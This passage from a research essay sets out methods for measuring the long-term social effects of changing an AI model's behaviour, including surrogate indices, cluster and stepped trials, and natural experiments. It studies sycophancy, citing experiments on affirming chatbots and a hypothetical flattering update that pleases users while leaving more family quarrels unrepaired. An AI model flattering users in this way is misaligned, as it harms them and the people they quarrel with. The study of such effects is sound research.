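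The lack of a group without AI is a bigger problem in a longer trial, because more happens in people's lives meanwhile. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users that found worse outcomes among the heaviest users. The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, though some people used it less. They assigned people to chat by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive one, and about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The revised version of the paper reports no significant effects of these assignments. Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since they had no group without a chatbot to compare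 with.

Averages over a whole trial may also hide the people most affected. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint statement with the MIT Media Lab about this research, reports that emotional use is concentrated in a small group even among heavy users. It adds that meaningful changes in behaviour and well-being may take longer to observe.

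A measured effect can change within a few days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days. The AI drew on a survey that one group had filled in beforehand, remembered earlier sessions with a second group, and did neither with a third. After the first session, the survey group was 0.39 points less inclined to take the AI's advice than the group without personalisation. The survey group's reluctance then wore off faster, and the fitted trends imply that about half of the gap was left by the fifth day. Feelings of closeness to the AI grew at about the same rate in all three groups, so repeated use affected closeness more than personalisation did.

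By the end, participants also found it more acceptable for people to seek friendship from chatbots. This doesn't establish that a norm changed within a week, because everyone had talked to an AI and answered the same questions twice, and either could have affected the answers. A norm also depends on what people expect of one another, and five days of private conversations do little to change those expectations.

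| Trial | People | Contact with the AI | Last measurement | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 15–20 minutes a day for 5 days | Day 5 | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute chat | 2–3 weeks later | No, hobby chat with AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | End of week 3 | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | End of week 4 | No |
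| Fang and colleagues | 981 | About 5 minutes a day on average for 4 weeks | End of week 4 | No |

In all the trials with repeated conversations, the measurements stopped when the conversations did, so these trials can't show whether an effect would last after people stopped using the AI or disappear within a week.

### Predicting the later result

Doctors testing a cancer drug often can't wait to see who survives, so they measure whether tumours shrink. Tumour size is a surrogate, an early measurement that they use to predict an outcome that takes longer to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction:

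1. Find records of people that include both the early measurements and the later outcome. The records needn't show who received the treatment.
2. Use these records to fit a model that predicts the later outcome from the early measurements and from background facts such as age. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Run a short trial of the treatment, take the same early measurements, and calculate the index for each participant.
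4. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

If the model is a simple weighted sum, the last step amounts to:

long-term effect = weight₁ × effect on measure₁ + weight₂ × effect on measure₂ + …

The weights come from the old records and the effects from the new trial.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside Riverside's later results, fitted a model on people from three other Californian sites, and applied it to Riverside's first 18 months of data on work, earnings and welfare payments. The resulting index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those 18 months would continue gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefits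 faded. With only three months of data, the index gave 1.1 points.

The method needs three assumptions. The first is that the short trial is a fair comparison, which random assignment ensures. The second is comparability, meaning that the early measurements predict the later outcome in the same way for people in the trial as for people in the records. The third is surrogacy, meaning that the version a person used affects the later outcome only through the early measurements, so knowing the version would not improve a prediction based on those measurements.

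An assistant that pleases users can easily break the third assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has records of people who quarrelled with a sister before they had an assistant. Each extra point of satisfaction on a 7-point scale, measured a month after the quarrel, goes with a 5-percentage-point higher chance that the two are on good terms three years later. An update that makes the assistant more flattering raises satisfaction by 0.6 points, so the index predicts a gain of 0.6 × 5 = 3 percentage points.

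In the old records, though, most satisfied people were satisfied because they had settled the quarrel. The update makes users satisfied without settling it, and fewer of them apologise. Three years later, the share of sisters on good terms is 2 percentage points lower than it would have been without the update, although the index predicted an increase.

It would help to ask the other sister, a month after the quarrel, how fairly the user had treated her. Suppose that in a model with both ratings, each point of the user's satisfaction adds 1 percentage point to the prediction and each point of the sister's rating adds 8. The flattering update raises the user's satisfaction by 0.6 and lowers the sister's rating by 0.3. The prediction becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 8 = −1.8, close to the true figure of −2. The remaining difference of 0.2 might come from users who now confide in the assistant instead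 of their sister, which neither rating measures.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. They also recommend using several surrogates, such as clicks and time spent on the seller's website.

Adding more surrogates can leave two problems unsolved. The first is that an easy-going temperament may make people both more satisfied after a month and closer to their sisters after three years. Researchers using these records would then overestimate how much good it does to raise someone's satisfaction. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a hidden trait like this can mislead the index even if the early measurements carry the treatment's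 whole effect. The second problem is that an assistant, unlike a training course, doesn't stop. It will keep advising the user in later quarrels, and measurements from the first month can't include those conversations.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared the index with the real results of nine long-running trials in development economics. On average, the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because some surrogates were missing. That is a quarter of the effect on social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The index would still be useful for large effects, but it would often be unreliable for small ones. A developer might not notice this, because the index usually comes with a narrow confidence interval that doesn't account for errors in the assumptions.

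Platforms accept such errors to decide faster. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which used tests from Netflix, argues that running more and shorter tests is worth some loss of reliability. That is reasonable for a company that can undo a poor choice about its home page, but it is harder to repair a relationship with a sister who has cut off contact.

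Researchers can't check an index for family quarrels until they have some long-term results. A short trial and the old records can't reveal a failure of surrogacy, because they include nobody for whom researchers know both the version of the assistant and the later outcome. Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, and their own work is a start for job training. To study how AI affects the way people treat each other, researchers would have to begin with records from before people had AI advisers, where comparability is doubtful. Someone who felt calm a month after a quarrel in 2015 had probably talked to a friend or sister, while someone who feels calm now may have talked only to an assistant.

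### Versions change faster than norms

Even a three-week trial can be published after the model it tested has been retired. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their studies between January and April 2026 on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. Luettgau and colleagues used a version from May 2024 and published in 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, changed how it handled sensitive conversations that October, and had reached GPT-5.6 by August 2026.

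The mismatch is far worse for norms. Suppose, for illustration, that a version lasts six months and a norm takes five years to change. By the time researchers can see the effect, users will have gone through ten versions, and the first may have contributed little to any change in the norm.

A researcher can ask how using one version for six months affected people over the next five years, or how using an assistant that behaves in a certain way for five years would affect them. A developer deciding whether its assistant should keep asking about the other side needs to answer the second question, for which the assistant's behaviour matters more than which model it is. Ibrahim and colleagues made one model affirming or neutral mainly through its instructions, and a developer could do the same with a newer model. Their findings are therefore still relevant to any assistant that affirms its users,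 though less so if it also remembers them or speaks to them aloud.

There are three main ways to keep measuring while the versions change.

**A long panel follows the same people for years.** Researchers question users, and the people close to them, at regular intervals and record which assistant the users had. This is the only one of the three methods that an outside research group could run without a developer's help. Panels can show whether an effect fades or reverses, and they produce the records that a surrogate index needs. Their main problem is that people drop out. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 11% of participants didn't finish. If a panel lost members at that rate every month, fewer than 2% would remain after three years. A short survey twice a year would keep many more members than daily conversations. But a panel by itself contains no fair comparison, because people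 choose their assistants and developers usually give everyone an update at about the same time.

**A company could keep some people on an old version.** This holdback group would provide the missing comparison, and Facebook's two-year test shows that a company can maintain one. But newer models tend to make fewer factual errors, so people kept on an old one for years would get worse answers about medicines and taxes as well as about quarrels. The comparison would also become less useful, because after two years the groups' assistants would differ in capability as well as in what they encourage. Some people in the old group would leave for a rival product.

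A developer can avoid much of this by giving everyone the newest model and varying only the behaviour being studied, through the system prompt or by training two variants. It then has to build and test two variants at every release. If one group begins to suffer, the developer must end the experiment, even if that means never learning the long-term result. Sigerson and colleagues note that platforms tend to stop tests with very large effects early, whether the effects are good or bad, so the tests that run for years are not typical.

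**Researchers can judge a series of updates together.** One group receives every update with the behaviour included, the other receives every update without it, and researchers compare the groups after several years. This can show the effect of using an assistant with that behaviour for five years, but not which update caused a difference. Sigerson and colleagues list separating the updates as an unsolved problem. The behaviour may also drift. One model might ask a gentle question about the sister and a later one might argue her case at length, yet both "consider the other side". The developer therefore has to define the behaviour in writing and test each new version against that definition. It also has to keep the two groups apart for years, despite changes in management and pressure from product teams to return those users to the normal product.

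The best approach for the quarrel update would combine early and late measurements. For three years, the developer could follow the pairs it had recruited before they quarrelled. It would give the behaviour to a random half of the pairs and every other improvement to all of them. Researchers would question both people in each pair after one month, six months and each full year. The registration would specify in advance that the two-year answers decide whether the update counts as an improvement. Otherwise, the developer could stop at whichever result looked best.

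The developer can't leave its product unchanged for two years, so it has to act on the early answers too. If people who fear their partners give way more often in the first month, that is reason enough to withdraw the behaviour, since waiting would expose more of them to harm. If more pairs report a fair hearing in the first month, the developer can keep the behaviour but shouldn't yet claim that it did good. After three years it would know which one-month answers had predicted how the pairs were getting on later, and it could ask the same questions to judge its next value change sooner.

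## Designing a randomized comparison

A developer that follows pairs of people for three years has to estimate how they would have got along without the quarrel update. The woman who shouted at her sister might have asked the old version, a rival company's assistant, or a friend, or she might have asked nobody and kept brooding. Each alternative calls for a different control group, and the choice could change whether the update looks good or bad.

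### Compared with what

*Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) raises this problem about the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which an affirming AI left people less willing to repair a conflict than a disapproving one did. Tappin agrees that the experiments measured the effect of more versus less sycophancy. But he thinks they don't show that sycophantic AI leaves people worse off than they would otherwise be, because hardly anyone would otherwise have consulted an AI instructed to find their conduct morally unacceptable. Many would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might take their side even more readily than the AI. The finding that models affirm people more often than humans do has the same limitation, since the humans were mostly advice columnists and strangers on Reddit.

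The choice of control group can decide whether a chatbot seems to help. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes chatting with GPT-3, chatting with an anonymous stranger, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount after talking to GPT-3 or to the stranger, and didn't fall in the other two groups. GPT-3 therefore showed a benefit over YouTube but little or no benefit over talking to a stranger. The experiment had no group that spent the time with friends.

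Tappin mainly wants to know whether having chatbots makes people better off. A developer judging a value change is asking only whether the new version does better than the old one, so the control group should be people using the old version, with everything else the same. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues come closer to this design than Tappin's criticism might suggest. Cheng and colleagues checked that their affirming model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so it was a fair stand-in for the products people already had. A developer would test its planned update in place of their disapproving model, which no company would release.

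A trial that compares the new version only with the old one can't show whether people should ask an assistant about their quarrels at all. Suppose 50% of quarrels end fairly when people ask the old version, 54% when they ask the new one, and 58% when they talk to a friend. The update is an improvement, but people would do better to talk to a friend. To find this out, the developer needs another group of people who are asked to talk to a friend first.

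Some users may also respond to the update by turning to friends or to a competitor's flattering assistant. What happens to them there is part of the update's effect, so researchers have to keep them in the comparison.

### Assigning users one at a time

In the simplest design, a computer randomly assigns each account to the old or new version. Developers already run A/B tests this way, so keeping some accounts on the old version for comparison is easy to set up. The design fits outcomes that depend on the user alone, such as how well she can argue both sides of a new dispute without the assistant.

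The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none, and the 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists. For *d* = 0.2, each group needs 392 people. For *d* = 0.02, each group needs 39,200, because detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people.

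An effect of 0.02 standard deviations can be large enough to matter. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, cite an estimate that affective polarization, meaning Americans' hostility towards the other political party, has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so an effect of 0.02 would match about a year of that growth. Broad outcomes also tend to move little even when people change their habits a lot. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* combines several experiments in which people gave up Facebook temporarily, and finds an average gain in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations. An assistant that merely gives different advice about quarrels will probably change its users' general well-being by less.

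Most users won't bring the assistant a quarrel during the trial, and including them makes the effect much harder to detect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the update improves how quarrels end by 0.2 standard deviations, but only 2% of users have one to discuss. The average effect over all users is then 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 980,000 people per group. If the developer instead assigns a version when someone first describes a quarrel, before the assistant answers, 392 people per group are enough, provided all of them stay in the analysis.

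### When only one sister has the new version

Both people in a quarrel may use the same assistant. Suppose that 50% of quarrels between sisters end fairly when both have the old version, and 60% when both have the new one. When only one sister has the new version, 45% end fairly, because she admits that she may have been wrong while the old version assures the other sister that she was right. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

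Giving everyone the update would therefore raise the share of fair endings by 10 percentage points. The table shows what a test that assigns people individually would find, depending on how many users have the new version.

| Share of users on the new version | Fair endings, users on the new version | Fair endings, users on the old version | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45.2% | 50.0% | −4.8 points |
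| 50% | 52.5% | 47.5% | +5.0 points |
| 99% | 59.9% | 45.1% | +14.8 points |

In a pilot with 1% of users, nearly everyone who has the new version is quarrelling with someone who has the old one, so a good update looks harmful. A 1% holdback group makes an update look better than it is, because nearly all the group's opponents have the update and its members do worse than they would if nobody had it. A larger sample would not correct either error, since both come from who is quarrelling with whom.

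The developer can avoid this by recruiting pairs before they quarrel and giving both sisters the same version. The comparison is then 60% against 50%, which measures the effect of a full release on quarrels between users.

Effects on other people can be larger than the effect on the person treated. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier experiment that randomised messages about voting among 61 million Facebook users. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because of the messages' effect on their friends, nearly all of them close friends. A study of the direct effect alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes. The quarrel update is supposed to change how users treat someone else, so if it works, it has to affect that person.

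### Assigning whole towns

If the update changes what a whole circle of friends thinks is normal, pairs are too small a unit, and researchers have to assign whole communities, as Paluck did in her study of a radio soap opera in Rwanda. Everyone in one town gets the new version, while another town keeps the old one. The researchers can also interview people who never use the assistant.

This takes many more people, because residents of a town resemble one another. They share employers, schools and local news, so the thousandth interview in a town adds less information than the first. Researchers multiply the sample they would otherwise need by the design effect:

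design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people measured in each town, and *ρ* (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between towns rather than between people in the same town. It is 0 if the towns don't differ and 1 if everyone in each town gives the same answer.

Even a small *ρ* matters when the towns are large. With 10,000 people per town and *ρ* = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101. Detecting an effect of 0.02 then requires about 4 million people (about 400 towns) per group, instead of 39,200.

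| People measured per town | Design effect | People per group | Towns per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 78,000 | 780 |
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 431,000 | 431 |
| 10,000 | 101.0 | 3,959,000 | 396 |

Interviewing more people per town soon stops helping much. The researchers need at least 392 towns per group (39,200 × 0.01), however many residents they interview in each. Interviewing 1,000 people in each of 431 towns would be much better than interviewing 10,000 in each of 396. If *ρ* were 0.05, they would need at least 1,960 towns per group.

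The same formula covers pairs, for which *m* is 2. If *ρ* between two sisters' answers is 0.5 (an invented value), the design effect is 1.5, and the trial needs 29,400 pairs per group. Assigning pairs requires far fewer people than assigning towns, so a researcher should assign towns only for outcomes that can't be measured in pairs, such as local norms.

Assigning versions by country is worse still because there are so few countries. Suppose a developer assigns the new version to 50 countries and the old one to another 50. If *ρ* is 0.01, the smallest effect it can reliably detect is 0.056, however many people it surveys. For an outcome that varies a lot between countries, such as trust in strangers, *ρ* might be 0.1, and the smallest detectable effect would be 0.18. Assigning by country therefore makes sense only for a large effect that spreads nationally, perhaps through television or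 schools. Researchers can detect smaller effects by matching similar places before assigning them, or by surveying everyone beforehand and adjusting for the earlier answers.

Assigning versions by town also doesn't fully separate them, because people commute and move, and the sister may live 300 miles away in a town with the other version. A social network company knows who is friends with whom and can group users accordingly, but the developer of an assistant usually lacks this information. The developer can ask participants where the other person in a quarrel lives and, if it planned this in advance, analyse quarrels within a town separately.

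To learn how the effect depends on how many users have the update, the developer can randomise in two stages. It first randomly assigns each town a share of users to update, such as none, a quarter, three-quarters or all, and then picks those users at random within the town. Comparing users of the old version in different towns shows how much they are affected by neighbours who have the new one. This would reveal the reversal in the sisters' example before a full release, though it requires more towns than a simple comparison.

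### Releasing in random order

A developer that has already decided to give everyone the update can still randomise who gets it first. In a stepped release, it sorts towns into batches at random and updates one batch at a time.

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | New | New | New | New |
| Batch 2 | Old | New | New | New |
| Batch 3 | Old | Old | New | New |
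| Batch 4 | Old | Old | Old | New |

Researchers compare towns within each month, so a holiday that affects quarrels everywhere isn't mistaken for an effect of the update. This design suits a developer that can't update everyone at once, or that won't leave any town without the update for long. It also lets the developer stop after the first batch if something goes wrong.

The comparison ends in April, when the last batch of towns gets the update, so researchers can observe at most three months of difference between the versions. A norm with the invented two-year half-life used earlier would show about 8% of its change in that time. In March, some towns have had the update for one month and others for two or three. A single average would blend early and later effects, so researchers should estimate them separately.

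The order in which places get the new version has to be random. If a company starts with English-speaking countries, or with places where regulators object less, the early and late groups differ in more than the version they have.

### Encouraging people to switch

Sometimes researchers can't assign versions at all, for example because the assistant offers both behaviours as a setting that users choose. They can still randomly invite some users to switch, or pay them to, and then calculate:

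effect of switching = difference in outcome ÷ difference in the share who switched

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of invited users turn on a setting that makes the assistant ask about the other side, and 10% of uninvited users turn it on anyway. The invited group ends up 0.01 standard deviations better off on average than the uninvited group. Since the invitation led an extra 20% of users to turn the setting on, the effect on those users is 0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05 standard deviations.

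This works only if the invitation has no effect on behavior except through the setting. A message like "try seeing your sister's side" might change how someone behaves even if they leave the setting alone. The invitation also shouldn't discourage anyone who would otherwise have switched. If it gets only a fifth of people to switch, the trial needs 25 times as many participants as it would if it got everyone to switch, or 980,000 per group for an effect of 0.02.

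Payment gets more people to comply. Allcott and colleagues offered Facebook and Instagram users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. A control group got $25 for deactivating for only the first week, so that both groups experienced leaving and being paid. The offer cut the share of people using the platform on a given day by about 83%. At that level of compliance, the trial needed only about 1.5 times as many people as one in which everyone complied.

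Among 19,857 Facebook users, those who left took less part in politics, by 0.167 standard deviations, mainly because they posted about it less and signed fewer online petitions. They also knew less about recent news. Their affective polarization fell by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reported an earlier experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections reduced political polarization and improved well-being. The later experiment ran in 2020, when people were hearing about politics from many other sources, which may explain why its polarization result differed. A trial of the quarrel update that ran only over the winter holidays could also give unrepresentative results.

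The gain in well-being reappeared in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025), which reports that people's emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations after they deactivated Facebook and by 0.041 after they deactivated Instagram.

An encouragement design measures the effect only on people who changed their behavior because of the encouragement. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 experiment, and about one in 530 ended up in the main analysis. Someone who will give up Facebook for $150 may get less from it than most people do. Similarly, users who accept an invitation to hear the other side were probably already willing to, and the effect on users who want only reassurance could be quite different.

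The experiment also shows why it is hard to create a control group that uses "nothing". People who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps and 1 more on news apps, so the measured effect includes any effects of those apps. It is also the effect of leaving while one's friends stay. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing Facebook for everyone could have broader effects, for example on what the news media cover.

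### Keeping the old version still

Another experiment from the same election shows how a control group can change without the researchers noticing. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the usual ranking of posts with a newest-first feed for one group of users. That group spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. After three months, their political attitudes were not measurably less polarized than the control group's.

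Meta was changing the usual ranking during those months. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that it made 63 emergency changes around the election, partly to show people less news from untrustworthy outlets. Using separate data from Meta, they estimate that such outlets' share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. If the whole 24% fall had applied throughout the experiment, the gap without the emergency changes would have been about 22%. The experiment began almost six weeks before the election, so the right correction is probably smaller, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Even so, readers who applied the result to Facebook's ordinary algorithm probably overestimated how much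 it reduced untrustworthy content.

Courthouse News reports that the project's independent observer said Facebook had publicly announced the algorithm change, but that the researchers hadn't discussed it widely. Meta says it was forthcoming about the measures.

The random assignment was still sound, but the emergency changes altered the feed Meta was comparing with the newest-first feed, and so changed what the comparison measured. A developer testing the quarrel update could make the same mistake, since it may adjust the system prompt several times in a month. It should save an exact copy of the old behaviour, log every change, and apply any urgent fix to both groups. If a fix touches the behaviour under test, the developer should report results from before and after the fix separately.

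Two related experiments also changed what people saw without detectably changing their political attitudes. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. Among 23,377 users, this had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the results rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, describes a test that removed reshared posts. Untrustworthy sources' share fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, but polarization did not differ significantly.

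I don't think the small effects in the Facebook trials mean that changing an assistant's answers will do just as little. Political posts are a small part of what people see on Facebook, and Facebook is only one of many places where they hear about politics. But an assistant may be the only adviser someone tells about a quarrel, so a change in its advice could matter more. The participants had also used Facebook for years before the trials began, and three months may be too short to undo the effects. There was also some interference, since, as Iyer notes, people with the newest-first feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm had ranked.

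The scale does carry over. By the simple formula, a trial with two groups of about 11,700 people should be able to detect an effect of 0.037, but Nyhan and colleagues report that they could detect 0.019 for affective polarization. The gain probably comes largely from adjusting for participants' survey answers from before the trial. It is equivalent to having almost four times as many people, and it requires only an extra questionnaire.

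### Switching on and switching off

Removing a behaviour may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on the social network X by switching some people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, while switching others the opposite way. Nearly 5,000 Americans took part for seven weeks in 2023 (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). Turning the algorithm on made opinions on current issues more conservative, but turning it off had no comparable effect.

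The likely reason is that the algorithm had introduced people to new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* gives this explanation and adds that the experiment found no effect on which party people said they supported. If the researchers had tested only the switch to a chronological feed, they might have concluded that the algorithm didn't matter.

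An assistant can leave similar traces. It may remember what a user said about her sister, and she may be in the habit of confiding in it instead of her friends. People who have used the flattering version for two years might therefore respond weakly to the quarrel update, even if the flattering version had changed them a good deal. A developer can test for this by also randomising new users, who have no history with either version. If the update affects new users more than existing ones, some of the old version's influence has persisted after the update.

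### Testing without the developer's help

Most experiments described so far needed the company's cooperation, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran theirs without it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They recruited X users to install a browser extension, a small program that can alter a web page before the user sees it. Whenever someone opened X's main feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked them for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices. The model flagged political posts that showed at least four of these signs.

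The extension moved flagged posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in a parallel experiment. Each experiment had its own control group, which installed the same extension and waited the same roughly three seconds for the feed to load, but saw the feed in its original order. After three days without changes, the treatment ran for a week, and 1,256 people finished the study.

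People who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American polarization. Both estimates are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the first of 0.15 to 4.06, but the effects went in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts were responsible. The final survey came the day after the treatment ended, so the study doesn't show how long the effects last. Neither experiment significantly changed how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted things, so a company watching only those figures could have missed the effect on feelings.

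Nyhan and colleagues, in the larger Facebook experiments, showed people less of everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts they expected to do harm. This may explain why the results differed, though the platforms, years and measures differed too. It is still a reason to vary one specific behaviour in an assistant, such as blaming the absent person, rather than its general tone.

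Outside researchers could adapt the method to chatbots. An extension might add an instruction to each message about a quarrel, asking the assistant to consider the other side, and add a neutral instruction of similar length for the control group. An added instruction might not work like a change the developer trains into the model, so the researchers would have to check the assistant's answers as well as the effects on people. They would also need both sisters to install the extension.

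Piccardi and colleagues had to tell participants to use X only through its website, because a browser extension doesn't work in the phone app. People who discuss a quarrel with an assistant late at night are probably using a phone, so an extension would miss those conversations. Researchers could give participants a separate chat app built on the same model, but then participants would lose the history and habits they have with their usual assistant. The company could also update the model during the study. That would affect both groups equally, but it might change what the control group represents, as Meta's emergency measures did.

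The other limit is sample size. A trial with as many people as Piccardi and colleagues had, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations without adjusting for earlier answers. That is enough to show whether an assistant substantially changes how people treat each other after a quarrel. Detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 60 times as many participants, and at present only the developers could easily reach that many.

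## Using staggered releases and other natural experiments

Outside researchers can rarely assign people to versions of an assistant, but a release sometimes creates a comparison for them. Suppose the quarrel update reached some countries in March, because the developer had finished testing it in their languages, and the rest in September. For those six months, researchers can use the second group to estimate what would have happened in the first without the update. This is a natural experiment, a comparison created by events rather than by a researcher's random assignment. It can cover whole populations, including people who never open the app. But the estimate may be wrong if the early countries were already changing in a different way from the rest.

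### Comparing two changes

Suppose researchers survey people a month after a serious quarrel and ask whether they have repaired it. These figures are invented:

| | Before March | By September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update arrived in March | 40% | 43% | +3 points |
| Update had not arrived | 41% | 43% | +2 points |

Someone who looked only at September would see no difference between the groups. Someone who looked only at the early countries would credit the update with three points. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

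(43 − 40) − (43 − 41) = 1 percentage point

Measuring changes removes the effect of fixed differences between the countries, such as how close families are. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that happened everywhere, such as a summer in which people had more time to reconcile.

The remaining point is the effect of the update only if repair would have risen by the same two points in both groups without it. This is the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't check it directly, because they can't see how repair would have changed in the early countries without the update, but they can look for signs that the assumption is false.

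Researchers can first check whether the early countries were already improving before the update. If repair there had gone from 38% to 39% to 40% over the previous year while the other countries stayed at 41%, that gain of a point every six months would account for the whole estimate. Researchers can also pretend that the update arrived a year earlier and repeat the calculation, which should then give about zero. Or they can try an outcome that the update shouldn't affect, such as visits to the dentist. If those rise by a point too, something other than the update is affecting the early countries. Even if the estimate passes all these tests, the update may have coincided with another change, such as a new school programme on handling conflict.

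A difference of one point is also hard to measure. With 10,000 people in each of the table's four cells, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 2.9. Larger surveys would narrow it, but countries also change for unrelated reasons. If each country's change typically differs from the common trend by one point, and each group has ten countries, the interval can't get much narrower than 0.1 to 1.9, however many people the researchers survey.

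When an update is released in stages, places that already have it can be a misleading comparison, because its effect may still be growing there. Suppose the update raises repair by one point in its first six months and by two more in the next six. Country A gets it in January and country B in July. Between July and December, B gains one point and A gains two. A researcher who uses A as the comparison would wrongly conclude that the update lowered repair in B by one point. Comparing B only with places that don't have the update yet avoids this error.

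### Cable television in Indian villages

The closest precedents for a value change across a population come from older media. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2007) used a survey of 180 communities in India, most of them villages, carried out in 2001, 2002 and 2003. At the start, 65 had cable television. Another 21 got it during the survey, and 94 did not. In villages that got it by 2002, the share of people who watched television every week rose from 40% to 80%. Popular serials showed city women who worked outside the home, ran businesses and controlled money.

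Interviewers asked women whether they needed permission to go to the market, whether they wanted their next child to be a boy, and in which of six situations a husband would be justified in beating his wife. More than 60% of the women accepted beating in at least one situation. After cable arrived, women accepted it in fewer situations, reported more autonomy and were less likely to prefer a son. More girls went to school, and women had fewer children. Jensen and Oster estimate that the effect was about as large as that of five more years of education. They also estimate that 45–70% of the gap between rural and urban areas disappeared within two years, although cable had reached the average village only six or seven months before the interviewers returned.

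Women in places with cable accepted beating in more situations than women in places without it, so a simple comparison would have suggested that television made attitudes to violence worse. The difference probably arose because cable was common in Tamil Nadu, where women accepted beating in three situations on average, compared with one or two elsewhere. That regional difference existed before cable, so comparing changes in attitudes over time removes it. Jensen and Oster also checked that changes in attitude between 2001 and 2002 did not predict which villages would get cable in the following year, though with three rounds of interviews they could check little more than that.

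Women may simply have learned from television which answers interviewers want to hear. Jensen and Oster point out that births and school enrolment are harder to misreport, and argue that a change in what people consider the correct answer may itself be progress.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of Jensen and Oster's results with the original data and code, but the findings looked weaker when they examined how the measures had been built. One of the six questions about wife-beating was supposed to concern a wife whose family had not provided expected money or jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who took household money and misused it or spent it on herself. That question contributed most to the result, and without it the effect on tolerance of violence was smaller and only marginally significant. Answers to three of the six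 questions showed no response to cable.

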